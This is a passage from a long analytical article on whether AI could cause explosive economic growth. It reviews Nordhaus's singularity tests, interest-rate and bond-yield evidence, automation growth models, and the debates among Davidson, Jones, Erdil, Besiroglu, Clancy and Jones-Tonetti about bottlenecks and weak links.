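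His calculation for consumers contains an arithmetic error. Their purchases of information technology are about 2.5% of GDP, and he supposes that official figures understate productivity growth in these products by 10% a year. He calculates that overall productivity growth would then be understated by 0.025% a year, but 2.5% of 10% is 0.25%. An understatement of that size would matter substantially to anyone trying to explain the productivity slowdown, but it is far too small to hide explosive growth.

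### Changes between the versions

The list of tests changed from one version to the next. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a review of the 2015 draft on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson treated σ as separate from the six tests and said that the best estimates put it below 1. The 2017 revision counts σ as one of the six and calls the evidence ambiguous. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion by readers of the published article, includes in its summary two signs that the 2017 revision leaves to its appendix. Capital should become very cheap, but outside computing its price has fallen slowly. Wages should accelerate, but in private business their growth slowed from 2.6% a year in the 1990s to 1.5% in 2000–13.

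Nordhaus also made his conclusion a little more cautious. In the published introduction, which Climateer Investing's *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, he calls it "tentative" and presents the tests as a source of early warning. The evidence was already old by then, as the data files that Nordhaus (2021) deposited with the article date from 2014 to 2019.

Hanson had spent years asking for this kind of work. He wrote that Nordhaus's model was far from the only possible economic model of a singularity, but that it "sets a good standard for future efforts", and he asked whether anyone could find a simple, concrete model that fitted the data better. Overcoming Bias was one of the few places where someone who expected machine intelligence to transform the economy would accept a negative result this way. The result applied only to one particular model, in which growth accelerates while the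 rate of innovation never changes.

### How early the tests could detect an explosion

That constant rate of innovation is the main reason the tests provide little evidence about Good's argument. In the simulation, capital improves by 10% every year. Machines do no research, and growth accelerates only because capital replaces labour in ordinary production. Nordhaus points out that this differs from older theories of growth through ideas, in which the acceleration comes from research. He also discusses machines that take over "the task of automating tasks", but he does not model them and calls the discussion highly speculative.

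His model approaches a singularity slowly because of the same assumption. If AI systems began to improve themselves, A might grow by 10% one year and 50% a few years later, and the dates he extrapolated from decades of slow change would be useless. Even rapid automation of AI research, such as Anthropic has reported, would not show up in any of the six indicators until the resulting systems had spread through a large part of the economy.

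The tests are better at showing whether explosive growth in GDP has already begun. An economy can hardly grow by 20% a year without a rise in measured productivity, and the tests found no such rise. Later evidence is consistent with this result, including both the Foundation for American Innovation's growth figures and the Federal Reserve economists' study of AI and productivity.

It is harder to say how much this should lower the odds of a later explosion. One participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?* accepted the slow trends as evidence and, based on such economic arguments, put the chance of a singularity by 2100 at less than 50%. But they thought Nordhaus's method was no more trustworthy than the extrapolation from thousands of years of growth in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Nordhaus's method used fairly little data from a short period and made stronger assumptions about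 technology. As a compromise, the participant suggested that slow growth tends to persist for a while, so the current stagnation should delay any acceleration by at least 20 to 40 years compared with the long-run extrapolation. This estimate is a guess, but it is a reasonable way to use both kinds of evidence.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Nordhaus's indicators measure what has already happened. Financial market prices depend on what investors expect, so they might give a warning decades earlier. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes watching long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation.

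People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now and a good reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate. Economists summarise this in a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + δ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly probability of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and θ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. At θ = 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much.

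Let ρ be 1% and θ be 1. With growth of 1% and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 2%, not far from its level in rich countries. If people expect growth of 30%, the rate rises to 31%. If they expect growth of 1% and a 10% chance of extinction each year, it is 12%. The main attraction of the method is that expecting either a good or a bad outcome raises the rate.

Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, a government might seize the profits of a company that built such powerful AI, and the company might not be listed on a stock exchange. Faster growth can also lower share prices, because the higher interest rates that come with it reduce what future profits are worth today.

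To check whether growth and interest rates move together, Chow and colleagues used government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, which show the real rate directly. They compared these rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years. For countries without such bonds, they estimated the real rate by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary interest rates. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, the real rate rose by about half a point on average, which implies a θ of about 0.5. At that value, expected growth of 30% would mean a real rate of about 17%, still far above normal.

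The relationship is loose, however. In the regressions, changes in expected growth explain at most 10% of the changes in real rates. The data also contain nothing like growth of 30%, and the 2023 paper's attempt to show causation, using announcements of new patents, was unfinished.

In a January 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

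### What low rates can rule out

There is another possibility, which the simple formula hides because it treats growth as certain. Suppose investors think that consumption will grow by 1% a year for 20 years, and that an explosion may then raise growth to 30% for the following ten. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, the real rate on a 30-year bond depends on the chance they give to the explosion:

| Chance of an explosion after 20 years | Real rate on a 30-year bond |
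|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

A bond is worth most to its owner if there is no intelligence explosion, so its price depends mostly on that outcome. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect an explosion, but they are compatible with investors seeing a one-in-ten chance of one, which would be enough to worry about.

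Halperin, a former trader of inflation-linked bonds, reviewed the recent evidence in the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*. Long-term real rates in rich countries were negative in 2020–21 and rose by two to three percentage points over the next four years. In the table above, a change from no chance of an explosion to an even chance raises rates by two points. But Halperin thinks AI was probably not the cause, since central banks were raising rates to fight inflation, and he knows of no definitive way to separate the two effects. He had always intended the test to detect changes too large for anything else to explain.

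The test also depends on who trades. A few well-informed people can correct the price of a share within days, but a bet on interest rates in the 2040s ties up money for years and may lose heavily in the meantime. Halperin compares this to betting markets that give hopeless candidates a real chance four years before an election, because betting against them for that long isn't worthwhile. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose arguments with Halperin inspired the original essay, now runs a fund that reportedly holds about $1.5 billion. He expects rates to rise once bond traders take AI into account, but a fund of that size cannot move the market for government debt by itself.

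Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that very few people in finance were thinking about transformative AI when the essay came out. More have since started to, but on average the ten-year growth forecasts of banks and consultancies have hardly changed. Some investors may have considered an intelligence explosion and rejected it, while others may never have considered it. Interest rates can't be used to distinguish between the two groups, just as economists' silence can't be used to tell which of them rejected the idea.

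### Whether faster growth must raise interest rates

Several economists doubt that rates would rise even if investors expected explosive growth. According to Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), "economic growth" is not really one thing. The formula assumes that people value extra money less as they get richer. Chow and colleagues concede that this assumption may fail if growth brings new products. A person with ten times today's income might not care much about another car, but might care a lot about a new treatment that adds years of healthy life, and would save to afford it. The assumption may also fail if people mostly care about how their income compares with other people's, because an explosion that made everyone richer would leave those comparisons unchanged. Neither objection applies to the risk of extinction.

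Uncertainty can also offset the effect of higher expected growth, because people save more when the future is risky, which lowers interest rates. In the simplest version of the formula, with θ = 1, the interest rate falls by half the variance of growth. The standard deviation of yearly growth would have to reach about 42 percentage points to cancel the effect of expected growth rising from 2% to 11%, so uncertainty about average growth seems unlikely to be enough.

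Uncertainty about who gains could matter much more. A worker who expects machines to take over most jobs has a strong reason to save, however fast the economy grows. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has a model in which some people gain more than others. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises from 6% to over 20%.

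An earlier model by Maresca has the opposite result. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households accumulate wealth partly for the strategic advantage it will give them once AI arrives, and interest rates rise well before any breakthrough. Nordhaus, by contrast, wrote in 2017 that real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. That seems to contradict his own equations, in which each unit of capital produces more every year and its owners receive almost all of the output. Because careful economists disagree even about the direction of the effect, low interest rates are weaker evidence against an explosion than they first appear.

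### Bond yields around AI releases

Economists can also look at how interest rates change when there is news about AI, rather than at their level. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) grouped the major model releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024 into 15 events. They tracked US government bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. If investors saw each new model as a step towards explosive growth or extinction, yields should have risen.

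Long-term Treasury yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around major AI model releases, and stayed down. Yields on inflation-linked and corporate bonds behaved similarly. The fall usually began before the release, which Andrews and Farboodi think may reflect the early access that some outside experts had. In their model, the fall implies that a typical release led investors to expect slower growth, or to lower their estimate of the yearly probability of "doom" or "bliss" by about 0.13 percentage points. Bliss is growth so fast that material scarcity ends. It has the same effect on bond prices as doom, because a bond's payment is worthless to its owner in either case. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously but found the new models disappointing.

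That reading is hard to accept in full. Unless expectations recovered between releases, 15 such falls would lower the yearly probability of doom or bliss by about two percentage points, so investors would have had to start 2023 with a probability at least that high. The windows are also wide enough to include a good deal of other news. If they did not overlap, 15 periods of 31 trading days would fill most of the roughly 500 trading days in those two years. For example, Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, four days before GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out, and frightened investors bought government bonds, which lowered yields.

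Andrews and Farboodi average across releases to cancel out the effect of other news. With only 15 events, though, a single unrelated fall of half a percentage point would produce a quarter of the average they found.

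## What happens to growth when machines replace labour

Nordhaus's simulated economy took most of a lifetime to explode because its machines could only partly replace workers. If machines could do everything workers do, ordinary growth models predict that fast growth would soon follow, and most predict that it would keep accelerating. Economists who doubt the forecast suspect that something else would hold output back, though they seldom dispute the mathematics. They also hesitate to apply models of 2% growth to a world so unlike the one those models describe.

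### Workers that output can buy

Economists call an input accumulable if investing output yields more of that input. Machines and buildings are accumulable, and labour roughly was too until the demographic transition. A machine that could do any job would make labour accumulable again, because firms could spend output on machine workers, which would then make more output.

A small example shows how much this changes. Suppose an economy's output is

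Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. With 100 of each, output is 100 units a year. A machine costs one unit, people invest a fifth of output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year.

If the 100 workers are all human, the first year's investment increases the number of machines by 15% but output by only 4.8%, because the same people now have more machines to run. Each further machine adds less output. At 800 machines, output reaches 200 and investment 40, but 40 machines also wear out each year, so growth stops. These diminishing returns to capital led growth theorists to look to technology for lasting growth.

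If firms can also buy machine workers for a quarter of a unit each, they get the most output by spending twice as much on machine workers as on ordinary machines. 300 units then buy 100 machines and 800 machine workers, which make 400 units a year. Firms then invest 80 units and lose 15 to wear, so the stock of 300 grows by 65, or 21.7%. The workforce grows at the same rate as the machines, so each machine has as many workers as before and output also grows by 21.7%, year after year. The 100 people soon make up a negligible part of the workforce. Returns to capital diminished earlier only because people were in short supply, so they stop diminishing once firms can buy more workers.

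The growth rate depends on what a machine worker costs. If each one cost one unit instead of a quarter, this economy would grow at only 5.6%, so even complete automation does not guarantee explosive growth.

Technology has stood still so far. If it improves by 1% a year, about the recent American rate, the growth rate itself keeps rising, as it does in Nordhaus's model once capital earns almost all income:

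| Growth of output | Human workers, fixed technology | Machine workers, fixed technology | Machine workers, technology improving 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 4.8% | 21.7% | 22.9% |
| After 10 years | 1.9% | 21.7% | 25.7% |
| After 20 years | 1.0% | 21.7% | 28.8% |
| After 30 years | 0.6% | 21.7% | 32.3% |

The acceleration in the last column is slow because technology still improves by only 1% a year. If machine workers also did the research, research effort could grow by 21.7% a year, like everything else. Technology would then improve by about 7% a year, according to Charles Jones's equation with a β of 3. Machines would multiply faster as a result, research effort would grow faster still, and output would approach infinity at a finite date.

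A β that high rules out an explosion when AI does the research and people do everything else, but not when machines also make the goods. The number of machines then grows exponentially even without new ideas, and research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. Using estimates by Bloom and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth accelerates as long as a 1% rise in all accumulable inputs raises output by more than 0.68%. If every input were accumulable, a 1% rise should raise output by 1%, because doubling every factory and worker should double output. Land or some other fixed input would have to account for nearly a third of production to prevent the acceleration.

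### What the models have in common

Trammell and Korinek first issued their review of these models in October 2020 and have revised it several times since. Their firmest result is that self-replicating machines would raise growth sharply and push labour's share of income towards zero. Automating research alone is less certain to produce an explosion.

With a fixed supply of land, growth would not keep rising, but it could still be much faster than today. Natural resources now earn less than 5% of income. If their share were 5% and machines did all the work, output would grow 20 times as fast as technology, compared with about 1.5 times as fast now. Technology improving by 1% a year would then produce growth of 20% a year. This assumes that better machines can partly make up for scarce land. If they can't, limited resources will eventually stop growth, though Trammell and Korinek think this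 unlikely in the foreseeable future.

Trammell and Korinek also answer the objection that a machine able to do all work might cost far too much. Even if its price never falls, a worker will eventually cost more than the machine as long as other technology keeps raising wages, and firms will then buy machines. They conclude that rapid growth will probably arrive at some point, whether or not economic data suggest that it is near. They report that updating Nordhaus's tests to 2025 leaves the conclusions unchanged, so the data still do not suggest that rapid growth is near.

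Economists' models differ on what happens to wages. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the robots have the same skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, existing workers earn more in total, though those in some occupations earn less. If land is scarce, however, wages can fall permanently.

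### Davidson's report and its reviewers

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy at the time, is a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. One of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, had estimated about an 80% chance that AI would multiply economic growth tenfold by 2100. In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson found that economics gave no good grounds for dismissing such a forecast.

He imagined Google announcing tomorrow that it had built robots able to do any job for less than a human being. Such robots, he argued, would restart the feedback loop that Kremer described, with machines in place of people, so growth should accelerate as it did before about 1880. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%, which he reached in steps:

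- a 45% chance that by 2080 AI can do any job that a person can do remotely;
- if so, an 80% chance that such AI tends to cause explosive growth, as the models predict;
- a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck gets in the way.

Multiplying these gives 27%, which Davidson raised to 30% to allow for causes other than AI. He wrote that on another day his answer might be 15% or 60%. He considered a slowdown more likely than an explosion, at about 40%, because the number of researchers can't keep rising if population growth fades. Erdil and Besiroglu later described the 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but Davidson's conditional estimate is about 60%.

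The 75% is the weakest number, since Davidson admitted that he had done very little research on bottlenecks. His most critical reviewer, the economist Benjamin Jones, also concentrated on bottlenecks. Jones had written the 2017 model of automated research with Aghion and Charles Jones. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, he praised the report's balance but thought growth of 30% "very unlikely".

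Jones first objected to the historical argument. Davidson had noted that world growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so a second tenfold rise, to 30%, had a precedent. Jones pointed out that the ratio depends on the starting figure. If early growth was really 0.03%, it rose a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make growth of 300% plausible. History shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson granted much of this, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same argument to rule out growth of 3%, and would have been wrong. His reply is a good reason not to dismiss 30% growth out of hand, but it isn't evidence that such growth is likely.

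Jones then said that after 25 years of 30% growth, people would be about 700 times richer (he rounded this up to 1,000). They would have to replace airports, aircraft and much else within a few years of building them, while pilots and airlines lobbied to stop them. Davidson answered that living standards could rise a long way without new infrastructure. Some people already spend a million dollars a year, about 100 times the world average, and 18 years of 30% growth would bring everyone to that level. Jones replied that poor countries have failed to adopt existing technology, mostly because of weak property rights, corruption and conflict, and he saw no argument that AI would fix these problems. Davidson countered that skilled migrants to poor countries earn almost as much as they would in rich ones, which suggests that a shortage of skill is also part of the problem.

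Jones's example of self-driving cars raises a deeper difficulty. The cars would replace drivers, but a traveller with ten cars arrives no sooner than a traveller with one. In the models, output can double when the economy makes a second copy of everything. A second copy is useful when the population doubles, because there are twice as many people to consume it. When the new workers are machines, the same number of people must want twice as much, and beyond some point they will want better things instead of more of the same. Erdil and Besiroglu see "some kernel of truth" in this objection and expect it to matter most if AI fails to speed up research. Korinek, who also reviewed Davidson's report, suggested that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow by 30% a year while the human economy did not.

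Jones and Davidson also estimated the effects of partial automation. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per head would rise by only 50%. Davidson, using what he took to be a standard elasticity of substitution of ⅔, found that output would quadruple. Either gain could produce a burst of fast growth if it came quickly, but neither could keep growth high indefinitely.

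By the end of the exchange, Jones and Davidson were closer than their opening statements suggest. Jones wrote that he found sustained growth of 30% very extreme, but that a limited period, "like a decade", seemed more plausible. Davidson's forecast was for at least ten years.

### Even odds by 2100

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth could reach 30% a year even if technology did not improve, provided that machine workers were cheap. They calculate that a machine worker would cost about $15,000, based on the price of AI chips in 2023 and a rough estimate of the brain's computing power. At that price, 30% growth would require people to invest a fifth of output, a normal rate for a rich country.

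The result is fragile. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assume, which is within the range of expert estimates, the machine worker costs $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produce. Chip prices have been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the cost would fall back to $15,000 in a little over eight years. The $15,000 also doesn't include a body. Industrial welding robots cost around $100,000 each, and adding one to every machine worker would raise the necessary investment to more than 80% of output. Many jobs need no robot, and mass production would make robots cheaper, but the calculation fits office work much better than construction or nursing.

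Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine objections, including regulation, scarce resources, slow automation and unreliable AI. They judge each "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth, and complain that most are not quantified. In the introduction, they give roughly even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by 2100, but in the discussion they give roughly even odds of explosive growth if AI can do nearly all work. These two estimates are consistent only if such AI is almost certain to arrive this century.

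They call any estimate below 20% for the second case unreasonably low, though they don't think high confidence is justified either. The Foundation for American Innovation considers their paper and Davidson's report useful as thought experiments but "limited methodologically".

### Two models that give a growth rate

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), fitted a model to American data and assumed that machines take over every task within a limited time. This is the model on Cunningham's list in which output grows by 18% a year, doubling roughly every four years. Wages first rise, because each worker concentrates on the few tasks that machines cannot yet do. Later they fall and stay low. Trammell and Korinek warn that the eventual wage is much less certain than the initial rise, because other versions of the model fit the same historical data but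 predict a different eventual wage.

Korinek and Suh assume a path for automation, whereas GATE, a model that the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, calculates one. In GATE, investors decide how much to spend on AI, and their spending determines how soon AI can do more of the work. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model, praised its realism about technology. In the model, for example, better hardware improves only newly installed chips, whereas better software improves all chips at once. Trammell and Korinek note that some elements of its calibration are speculative.

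GATE, a model on the same list, produces growth of 30% a year. The commentary *On Not Feeling the AGI* took this as a sign that Epoch AI understood the stakes better than the technology press did. Lead author Erdil doubts that such growth is near, but this does not contradict the model. GATE reaches 30% by letting AI take over all work, while a forecast must also allow for delays and obstacles that the model leaves out.

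### Clancy and Besiroglu

Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy who studies innovation, discussed these obstacles with Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a dialogue in the magazine *Asterisk*. They assumed AI that could do most or all human tasks and asked whether growth would then be at least ten times its past rate for a decade or more. Besiroglu, who was by then working on the paper with Erdil, put the probability at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

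Clancy accepted Besiroglu's account of the growth models but had doubts, first because growth has stayed at about 2% even as machines have taken over work from dockers, assembly-line workers and human "computers". Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each replaced a small part of production and required costly changes around them, while one AI system might take over many tasks at once. Among other obstacles, Clancy thought that any task left to people would hold back the rest, which is the idea behind the later weak-link models.

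*Regulation.* Doctors, lawyers and plumbers need licences, new drugs need trials, and new buildings need permits. Clancy expected governments to adapt these rules, but only as fast as democratic politics allows. Besiroglu answered that the cost of training a given AI system falls by about 60% a year, so hobbyists could soon afford what only the largest companies can afford now, and that enforcing a ban would take unprecedented surveillance. Falling costs do make it harder to control who builds AI, but a government can still refuse to give a machine a medical licence.

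Erdil and Besiroglu point out that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers between the 1780s and the 1840s, and both left anyway. But Britain was trying to keep a technology from other countries, which is a different task from limiting a country's own use of AI. Davidson gives a better reply, though also without numbers, that a single country that allowed full automation could outgrow the rest, and others would have reason to follow. Nobody on either side estimates how long regulation might delay growth.

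*Physical experiments.* Crops take a season to grow, diseases take years to progress, and engineers must build a rocket before they can learn why it fails. Besiroglu replied that researchers with a thousand times as much thinking to draw on would design better experiments, replace some with simulations, and test a hundred rockets at once instead of one a year. The thousand was only an illustration, and Clancy called the reply speculative. The reply seems more convincing for rockets than for medicine. A hundred parallel trials of a cancer drug can compare a hundred doses, but they still need five years to measure five-year survival.

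Clancy suggested that scarce inputs such as rare earth metals could limit growth. Besiroglu said a critic would have to show that the resource is vital, that even advanced technology cannot replace it, and that great effort could not increase its supply tenfold. He said he did not know whether rare earths meet these conditions. Trammell and Korinek think they don't, because low concentrations are common throughout the earth's crust and miners mostly need energy to extract them.

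Erdil and Besiroglu point out that sunlight brings the earth about a thousand times the energy that people use, and that people have built on only about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow roughly a hundredfold even if it used resources no more efficiently than today. At 30% a year, the economy would reach that limit in less than 18 years. The known resource limits therefore allow very fast growth, but only briefly unless efficiency also improves.

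They also ask how often growth has run into new limits in the past. They count one clear case, the end of population growth, and from it estimate a 40% chance that another limit will appear before growth rises tenfold. They lower this figure after looking at particular resources, but the estimate rests on a single event and could easily be too high or too low.

*A preference for human work.* People pay to hear live musicians although recordings are cheaper, and they may insist on human judges and teachers. Besiroglu did not answer this point in the dialogue, but he and Erdil address it in their later paper, with the most explicit calculation of the four. If people want human beings for 5% to 10% of today's tasks, output can still rise by a factor of thousands before those tasks limit it. On much less favourable assumptions, with 25% of tasks reserved for people and an elasticity of substitution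 of one third, output rises eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu count even this as explosive growth if it takes less than a decade, but to meet their own threshold of 30% a year, it would have to happen within eight years. The range of 5% to 10% is their judgment, and they cite no data on how people would choose if machines did the same work equally well.

Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks", with materials holding back some industries and time or regulation holding back others. He did not claim that any one of these would be enough on its own. Industries without a bottleneck might improve explosively, but their products would become so cheap that they would make up little of GDP.

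How much such a list should worry an optimist depends on whether the obstacles are independent. Suppose there are nine, each with a 10% chance of preventing explosive growth. The chance that at least one will is 61% if they are independent, but could be as low as 10% if they all depend on the same underlying fact. Erdil and Besiroglu think the obstacles are closely linked, because AI capable enough to solve one would probably help to solve the others. That is plausible for materials and experiments, but less so for laws and tastes, which greater intelligence does not obviously change.

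Clancy thought the whole debate rested on a similar question about how much can be worked out by reasoning alone. He doubted that "the tools of pure reason", here growth models and a little loosely relevant history, could reveal much about a world so different from any that people have observed. He suspected that AI would run into the same limit, in which case it might change the world more slowly than its admirers and critics expect. If reasoning alone were enough to predict that far ahead, a machine with far more intelligence could remake the world.

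Besiroglu ended less confident than he began, saying that any estimate between 25% and 75% would be reasonable. Clancy proposed that they meet again once GDP per head had tripled, which would take about 55 years at 2% growth or six years at 20%. Clancy returned to the subject in a 2026 essay.

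## Tasks that cannot be automated as limits on growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) had already built a growth model around an idea like Clancy's "billion little bottlenecks" in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a conference paper published in a book in 2019. They treated AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began more than 200 years ago, so they had to explain why automation had not already made growth explode. They attributed this to Baumol's cost disease, arguing that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve", however good an economy becomes at most things.

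### Automation without acceleration

An older model by the economist Joseph Zeira shows the difficulty. Machines take over tasks one at a time, σ between tasks is 1, and in the long run income per head grows at

growth = rate of technical progress ÷ (1 − share of tasks that machines do)

With technical progress of 1% a year, growth is 1.5% when machines do a third of the tasks and 3% when they do two-thirds. Automation should therefore have raised both growth and capital's share of income. But neither changed much in the United States for most of the twentieth century.

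Aghion and colleagues resolved this by setting σ below 1. Each newly automated task adds to the income of machine owners. But automation also makes the products of those tasks cheaper, and because they are poor substitutes for other products, people spend a smaller share of their income on them. In one simulation, these two effects balance. Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year until people do almost none, yet workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, and growth levels off at 2%.

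In another simulation, other technology improves too, and automation advances just fast enough to keep capital's share constant. Growth then keeps accelerating for 150 years. Nordhaus looked for a rising capital share as a sign of an approaching singularity, but growth in an economy like this one would accelerate without that sign.

The same reasoning applies to research. If machines take over a fixed set of research tasks, human researchers become the scarce input. Technology ends up at a higher level, but its long-run growth rate stays the same. If machines keep taking over more research tasks, a given number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer of them, which has the same effect as hiring. Charles Jones's equation becomes

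growth rate of A = (growth rate of R + gain from concentrating researchers) ÷ β

Technology can then keep growing even if the number of researchers does not. Steady automation of research raises the growth rate but does not make it keep rising forever.

### When the model still explodes

Aghion and colleagues found several routes to an explosion. If machines do every task in ordinary production and technology keeps improving, the growth rate rises without limit, as in Nordhaus's simulation. If machines do every task in research and β is below 1, output becomes infinite at a finite date, even if people still make all the goods. Bloom and colleagues put β for the whole economy above 3, so on their estimate automating research alone would not cause an explosion.

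With σ below 1, machines must do literally every task, because any that remain with people eventually limit the rest. With σ equal to 1, they need not. If machines do a share a of production tasks and a share b of research tasks, there is a singularity when

b ÷ (β × (1 − a)) > 1

If β is 3, this happens once machines do just over three-quarters of the tasks in both. Whether the last quarter matters therefore depends on σ.

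### The weak-link equation

Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, traces the idea of weak links, essential tasks that improve slowly, to a 1993 model by Kremer, partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because rubber seals became brittle in the cold. The equation is the one used earlier for machines and labour, with tasks in place of inputs:

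Y = (Y₁ᵖ + Y₂ᵖ + … + Yₙᵖ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 0.5, p is −1 and the formula simplifies to

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Yₙ

The stages of a journey add up in the same way. An infinitely fast aircraft would save the hours in the air, but not the hours spent getting to and from the airport.

Jones and Tonetti use the equation to ask what would happen if software became unlimited. If tasks that account for a share s of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

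(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, the outer exponent is 1 and unlimited software multiplies output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. Other values give the following results:

| Share of GDP that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| One third (all cognitive work) | +11% | +19% | +50% | × 3.4 |
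| Half | +19% | +35% | × 2 | × 8 |
| 95% | × 2.1 | × 3.6 | × 20 | × 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. They assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, earns half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. AI that was infinitely good at all cognitive work would then raise GDP by less than a fifth.

That calculation holds the output of every other task fixed, which in effect assumes that the displaced half of the workforce stops working. If those workers moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48%. This is still finite, but if it arrived within ten years it would add four percentage points to annual growth.

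Once AI can do nearly everything, the argument depends heavily on σ, as the bottom row shows. At a σ of 0.75, every task is still essential and output is still capped, but at 8,000 times its current level. An economy could grow explosively for decades before reaching that cap.

So the size of σ needs good evidence. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of published estimates that found a mean of 0.3, and newer studies that found 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates measure how easily capital replaces labour in general, including by taking over whole tasks. Substitution between tasks should be harder, so they treat the estimates as upper limits on σ.

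They also point to the share of business income going to computers, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s. By the early 2020s it had fallen to about 3.0%, although computing power had grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have kept rising. The decline agrees with Nordhaus's estimate of 0.6 for computers since 2000, but like other past data, it is weaker evidence about machines that could do a whole job.

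### How much past growth came from automation

Aghion and colleagues had shown what could happen under different assumptions. Jones and Tonetti tried to measure which assumptions fit the American economy. In their accounting, machines and people each have their own productivity at every task, and firms hand a task to machines when that becomes cheaper. Productivity growth then has two parts:

TFP growth = general improvement + capital's share × (machines' rate of improvement − people's)

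The March 2026 version of the paper gives −0.1% for the first part and 0.35 × 3.6% for the second for American private business from 1950 to 2023, for a total of about 1.2% a year. Almost all the growth comes from machines that improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible because a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than one in 1950.

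They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 without taking over any new tasks. Machines would have become extremely good at the third of tasks they already did, and the products of those tasks would have become so cheap that by 2023 capital's share of income would have been close to zero instead of 42%. Further improvement in the machines would then have added almost nothing to output. By this estimate, halting the automation of new tasks in 1950 would have removed at least 87% of TFP growth.

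The percentage depends on what counts as automation. A firm switches to a machine when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. By that definition, Jones and Tonetti put automation's contribution at zero. The 87% also counts machines' improvements after they take over a task. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a seminar they gave in February, Balsinde (2026) reports that the answer was "around half".

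#### Using ChatGPT to count tasks

No statistical agency records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti estimated it using ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They had it list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each sector that people could in principle do. They then asked what fraction of each task machines did in each decade, told it to rely on empirical sources, and averaged the answers. Machines' estimated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. These estimates imply that machines took over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year.

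If the count is roughly right, it is another reason to think σ is low. If σ were 1 and all tasks were equally important, capital's share of income would equal the share of tasks that machines do. Machines did 81% of the tasks in 2023, but their owners received only 42% of the income.

The count may be wrong, though. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti called it the key "weak link" in their results. In March they still planned to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. In the published instructions for the car industry, they ask ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the instructions for agriculture.

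If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, which is too small for the method to show that automation contributed much to growth. The choice of σ matters less, but the lost growth still goes from at least 57% with σ at 0.1 to at least 134% with σ at 0.5. A loss above 100% would mean that productivity had fallen.

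### Two simulated futures

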